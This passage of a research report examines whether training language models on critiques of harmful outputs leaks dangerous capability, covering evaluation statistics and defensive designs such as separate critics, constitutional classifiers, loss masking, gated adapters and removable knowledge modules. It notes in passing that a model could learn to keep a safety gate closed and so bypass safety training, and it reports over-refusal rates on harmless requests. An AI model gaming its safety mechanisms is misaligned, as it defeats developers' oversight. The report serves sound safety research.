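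The researchers should also measure at several points during training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmfulness scores for two Qwen models fluctuated widely while the models trained on ordinary quiz questions. If the researchers compare groups only at the end, one group could be at a high point and another at a low one.

A leak in the simulator would show that critiques can teach a model to do harm, but not how much they add to real hazardous knowledge. Pretraining already exposes real models to a lot of text about poisons and hacking, so critiques might add less new knowledge and bring out more of what the models learned earlier. A developer with suitable safeguards could repeat the experiment with real hazards, using WMDP for the knowledge questions.

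### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,273 questions, and two models each answer about half of them correctly. The scores depend partly on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate this uncertainty. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,273) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

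If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.0 points. The difference must then exceed about 3.9 points (1.96 standard errors) to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. In the cleaner mathematics and vision experiments, learning to judge outputs improved models' ability to produce them by roughly one to seven points, so the test could easily miss a leak of similar size.

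Comparing the models question by question is more precise. Two copies of one model will get many of the same questions right and many of the same ones wrong. Only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. If these make up a share d of the test's n questions, and the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about √(d/n).

| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Smallest significant difference | True difference that the test would detect 80% of the time |
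|---|---|---|
| 50% (no relation between the models' answers) | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 25% | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 10% | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

In the third row, for instance, the models differ on about 127 questions. If the critique-trained model is right on 75 of these and the other model on 52, the gap is 23 questions, or 1.8 points, which is just significant. The values in the last column are larger because chance can also make a real difference look smaller. If the true difference were 1.7 points, the test would miss it about half the time.

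Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out random variation in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score. However, ten questions about the same rule provide less evidence than ten about different rules. On one reading test, accounting for this kind of overlap tripled the standard error.

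A significant difference between two models still doesn't show that the critiques caused it. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two copies trained on identical text can end up with different scores. Researchers therefore need several training runs per group, and adding questions to the test can't replace them. If scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of one point, and each group has five runs, the group averages must differ by about 1.5 points for the difference to be significant.

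A broad test can also understate a serious leak. Suppose the critiques contain the answers to 30 of the 1,273 questions, and the model goes from getting half of those 30 right to getting all of them right. Its score on those questions doubles, but its total score rises by only 15 questions, or 1.2 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore report the knowledge test results separately for facts that the critiques contained, because learning one missing step in a dangerous plan could matter more than learning hundreds of other answers.

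### What the scores can miss

Multiple-choice questions are useful for this experiment because a model will often answer them even if it refuses to help with the same subject directly. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions whose refusals had been trained away. Both were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, although the altered versions refused far fewer open-ended requests.

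But the options on a multiple-choice test include the right answer, and someone planning harm has no such list. Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts showed that a model can recognise a fact that it can't recall. A model could also become more useful to a wrongdoer without learning new facts, by getting better at ordering the facts it already knows or noticing which one a plan has overlooked. These improvements might not change its multiple-choice score.

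A different weakness of harmfulness ratings is that a grader may not know whether an answer would work. For example, StrongREJECT gave high scores to some answers with little usable content from Orgad and colleagues' retrained models. A grader can also miss a real improvement. If a model's first sabotaged recipe already looks detailed and malicious, correcting the minute at which the oven door is opened may not change the rating, even though only the corrected recipe would make the cake sink.

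OpenAI's biology tests come closer to measuring practical help. For one, experts wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used and that were not available online. They then described what happened when someone carried out a step wrongly, and the model had to identify the mistake. Most of the biology tests Wallace and colleagues used are harmless in themselves but measure skills an attacker would also need. The elicited gpt-oss model did well on written biology questions but fell well short of experts at finding errors in protocols, so a high score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

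Finding the error in a protocol is a form of critique, so training on effectiveness-focused critiques could raise this score directly. Such a rise would matter even if it came from practice at the tested task, because an accurate critic can help someone whose plan keeps failing. A complete experiment should therefore also have a separate, unchanged model revise its failed recipes using each group's critiques, and count how many of the revised versions work.

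The most direct measure is uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) presents a framework for measuring it. In the baking experiment, volunteers who had never seen the simulator could try to sink a cake with help from one of the trained models. This would catch advice that looks good to a grader but confuses a beginner. However, with 100 volunteers per group and a success rate near 50%, a difference between two groups would have to be about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. A trial of that size could reveal a large practical effect from a leak, but it would miss most of the small changes that a question-by-question comparison can detect.

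## Training designs that keep the analysis and limit the leak

Developers who want good critiques must choose a training method without knowing how large the leak is. They can keep the critic separate from the assistant, change which text the assistant learns to write, leave some details out of the critiques, or confine hazardous knowledge to removable parts of the model. Researchers developed these methods for other purposes and did not measure leakage from critiques, so estimates of how well each would prevent it rest partly on inference.

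### A critic that users never query

The simplest design is to train one model to analyse harmful outputs and give users a different one. Whatever the first model learns about causing harm then stays in weights that users can't access.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-documented example. They are separate models that monitor conversations with Claude and stop an answer if it becomes dangerous. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained the first version:

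1. They wrote a constitution that listed permitted and restricted content. Explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals was not.
2. A model trained only to be helpful wrote requests in each category, with both harmful and harmless answers.
3. They translated and reworded these examples to make them more varied.
4. They trained one classifier to read requests and another to read Claude's answers. After each token, the second estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.

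The loss for the answer classifier has two parts, one for judging whether a text is harmful and one for predicting the text itself. The second part is meant to stabilise training, but it also trains the classifier to write the harmful answers in its training data. Someone with the classifier's weights might be able to make it produce such answers. This matters much less while the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, where it only supplies a score.

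In automated tests, the first version of Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2026 successor refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and adds about 1% to the computing costs of Claude Opus 4. The percentage added would presumably be higher for a model that is cheaper to run.

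Most of the saving in compute comes from two stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a very simple classifier that reads activations Claude has already computed. Only exchanges the probe flags as suspicious go to a separate model, which reads both sides of the conversation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious weakness but no single method that drew out detailed answers to all the test questions. Cunningham and colleagues still caution that no defence is perfectly robust.

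Training a probe doesn't change the model it reads, so it can't make that model more capable. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, use a similar design to judge what a user is trying to do. The language model stays frozen, and training adjusts only a small formula,

score = ω · h + b,

where h is the list of activations in the model's last layer, and ω and b are the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, that is 4,097 numbers. A critic this small can rank possibilities, but it can't tell a human reviewer what is wrong with an answer.

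A probe also depends on what the assistant already represents, so it may become too crude if a developer filters hazardous knowledge out of the assistant. A separate critic with its own knowledge would then be more useful.

### Training on the result and not the critique

A separate critic can still leak capabilities to the assistant if the developer trains the assistant on the critiques. The developer can reduce this leak by training the assistant only on the revised answer, as in Constitutional AI. The revised answer can still include ethical reasons, which seemed to produce much of the benefit in Anthropic's work on misbehaving agents.

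But a revision can contain the dangerous fact too. "Keep the oven door closed for the first ten minutes, or the sponge will sink" is sound baking advice, and it also shows a saboteur how to ruin the cake. Developers would have to check revisions for such warnings. The risk is greatest when the revised answer is meant to help with a hazardous subject, since refusals seldom need warnings of this kind.

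Training on verdicts gives the assistant even less text to learn from, but the risk depends on what the assistant is asked to judge. Small models got better at mathematics when they learned to judge whether solutions were correct, so a model might get better at sabotage by learning to judge whether it would work. Training on verdicts about whether the request was malicious should be safer.

If the assistant has to write critiques itself, the developer can remove the loss from only the dangerous phrases, as in the SLUNG experiments. Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger version that penalises the model for giving a risky word a high probability p, using the loss −log(1 − p). With this penalty, the model used the invented authors' names in 1.5% of its answers and got 22.3% of the questions fully right, both slightly better than when the loss was simply removed. However, the penalty made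 a model trained on toxic Reddit comments slightly worse at predicting harmless comments.

A model still reads a phrase when the loss on it is removed, and Rathi and Radford point out that it may learn about words it reads but doesn't have to predict. When Wang and colleagues added more toxic text without loss on the toxic words, the model's own writing still became somewhat more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training. Replacing the words with a placeholder avoids this, but it makes the rest of the text harder to follow. For example, a critique that reads "the door has to open [hidden]" would teach the model that timing matters without giving the time.

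### Leaving out the corrections

A developer can also train on harm-focused critiques and delete any correction that would make the harmful content work. This should block the most direct way for new technical facts to reach the model. The defender loses almost nothing in the case of the sabotaged recipe, because a reviewer needs to know that the oven-door instruction is there to ruin the cake, not when it would succeed. The defender loses much more in software, because a programmer needs the explanation of a flaw to fix it.

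OpenAI drew a similar line for GPT-5's answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a policy that allows general information about wrongdoing but forbids answers that make it materially easier. The policy lists troubleshooting as one form of forbidden help, and an effectiveness-focused critique of a harmful plan is troubleshooting. During reinforcement learning, each answer earned

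reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety earns 0.09, while a safe overview that scores 0.5 and 1 earns 0.5.

In a controlled comparison on 620 prompts about biological risks, this training was as safe as refusal training and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. The released models differed more. About 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. Yuan and colleagues note that the two models also differ in many other ways.

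These results show that a model can learn to stop before the dangerous details, but not that it has any less knowledge of them. To limit that knowledge, a developer has to delete the corrections before training on the critiques, because rewarding the finished model for discretion would not remove what it had already learned.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that models sometimes give unsafe answers even in abstract terms, and that small changes in a request's wording can change their responses. Severity scores can also leak capability, so developers who delete corrections should use coarse ratings or rate only the intention.

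Vaguer critiques weaken oversight. "This would humiliate the neighbour" is true of every version of the recipe, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which of a thousand flagged recipes to deal with first. It is also difficult to check, whereas if a critic points to the ninth instruction, the reviewer can look at that instruction and disagree.

Anthropic's own tests of its classifiers needed technical detail. To check whether an attack had extracted anything dangerous, Sharma and colleagues compared the answer with a list of the specifics that a useful answer would contain. A grader given only information about who might get hurt couldn't have made this comparison. In the 2026 tests, an answer counted as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many items as an answer from an unguarded model.

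A reasonable compromise is to train the assistant on critiques that only identify the dangerous passage, and let the private critic judge whether the plan would work. This suits chemistry better than software, where finding a flaw is often most of the effort of exploiting it.

### Explaining without assisting

Another approach trains the assistant to discuss why something is harmful without helping anyone do it. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026) call their version Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR). The model learns to help normally with harmless requests and to switch to an explanatory mode when helping would cause harm, discussing the ethical questions but giving no usable steps.

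ERR leaves the original weights alone and adds two components. A gate reads the activations partway through the model and outputs a number g between 0 and 1, which should be high for malicious requests. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, then change the later layers by an amount that depends on g:

output = W₀x + (g + ε) × adapter(x).

Here x is the input to a layer, W₀ is the layer's original weights, and ε is an optional minimum strength for the adapter. If g and ε are both zero, the model behaves exactly as it did before. The researchers trained the gate first and froze it, because otherwise the model could have learned to keep the gate closed, which would have bypassed the safety training.

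They tested ERR on two small models, using harmful requests presented as ethical dilemmas.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B with ERR | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B with ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 66% | 1% | 44% | 1% |
| Harmless requests refused (FalseReject test) | 42% | 60% | 11% | 14% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61% | 56% | 49% | 56% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 84.8% | 86.2% | 66.0% | 52.4% |

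This design protects impressively well but has considerable side effects. In theory the adapters don't affect ordinary questions, so the changes in general knowledge and programming suggest that the gate didn't close completely. Training on whole conversations reduced Llama's refusals of harmless requests to 19% but lowered its general knowledge score to 51%. Developers also have to work out where to put the gate and adapters in each kind of model.

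Chua and colleagues measured how often the models gave harmful answers, which mostly reflects willingness. ERR doesn't remove any hazardous knowledge, and someone with the weights could delete the adapters. But its training text should teach little that is new, because Llama-3.1-8B wrote the explanations and they deal with ethics rather than how to make a harmful plan succeed.

### Knowledge that developers can switch off

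Extra weights can also store the hazardous knowledge itself, so that deleting them makes the model safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents such a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), developed at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its shared weights and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the shared weights (half the time in the main experiment). Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. Training on ordinary text occasionally switches on a random module, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or keep it for approved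 users.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Removing modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, whereas GRAM needed one. With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 combinations.

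Roland and colleagues score a model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to match its performance. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were on. One topic scored 0.61 with its module off, compared with 0.65 after filtering. The score stays well above zero partly because general knowledge of English helps with any story.

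GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, it scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to forget, while filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). With filtering, what the model learns from unlabelled virology text goes into the shared weights, but in GRAM much of it still seems to collect in the virology module. This tolerance for missing labels would be useful for critiques, because nobody is likely to label every dangerous sentence correctly.

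The method worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Measured against ordinary models, removal was more effective in larger models, but these were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were meant to forget. Roland and colleagues describe the research as preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in production models. The researchers tested only how well the models predicted text, and they warn that clean separation may be impossible where harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily.

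The researchers haven't tested what happens when a GRAM model goes through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which is the most serious gap for critique training. Critiques of virology answers could put virology back into the shared weights. Removal held up well when the researchers retrained the models on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, but the 10,000 critiques in the earlier calculation came to two million tokens.

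A developer could try to avoid this by freezing the shared weights during critique training and updating only the virology module. The same model could then act as a knowledgeable critic inside the company with the module on, and as a public assistant with the module off, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Closed models and public weights

How useful each design is depends on whether the developer keeps control of the weights.

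| Design | What it limits | Closed model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | What critiques teach the assistant | Strong if the critic and its analysis stay private | Strong if the developer doesn't release the critic |
| Classifier that blocks harmful answers | What reaches users | Strong but imperfect, at little cost | Weak, because users can run the model without it |
| Training on revisions or verdicts | Learning from the words of the critique | Useful, but the assistant gets less practice at analysis | Equally useful |
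| Critiques without corrections | New technical facts | Useful outside software, but oversight is vaguer | Equally useful |
| ERR | Willingness to help with harm | Useful, with more wrongful refusals | Weak, because users can delete the adapters |
| Switchable modules | Access to hazardous knowledge | Promising, because approved users can keep access | Promising if the developer deletes the modules before release |

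For a closed model, the best design probably combines a private critic that judges how effective harmful outputs would be, an assistant trained on revisions with reasons that focus on harm, and a classifier that checks the assistant's answers. If the assistant turns out to have learned too much about how to cause harm, the developer can tighten the classifier or withdraw the model.

A developer can't recall published weights, so keeping hazardous knowledge out of them matters more than training the model not to reveal it. Deleting a module offers some protection, but Roland and colleagues expect that someone with enough data and computing power could train some of the knowledge into the model even if filtering had kept it out.

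Publishing a critic is a separate decision. Guard models are useful to other developers, and some are already public, but anyone can use a public critic to choose between harmful plans or to train another model. A critic that recognises malicious requests helps little with this, but one that can predict whether a dangerous plan would work is much riskier to publish, even if it never writes a plan.
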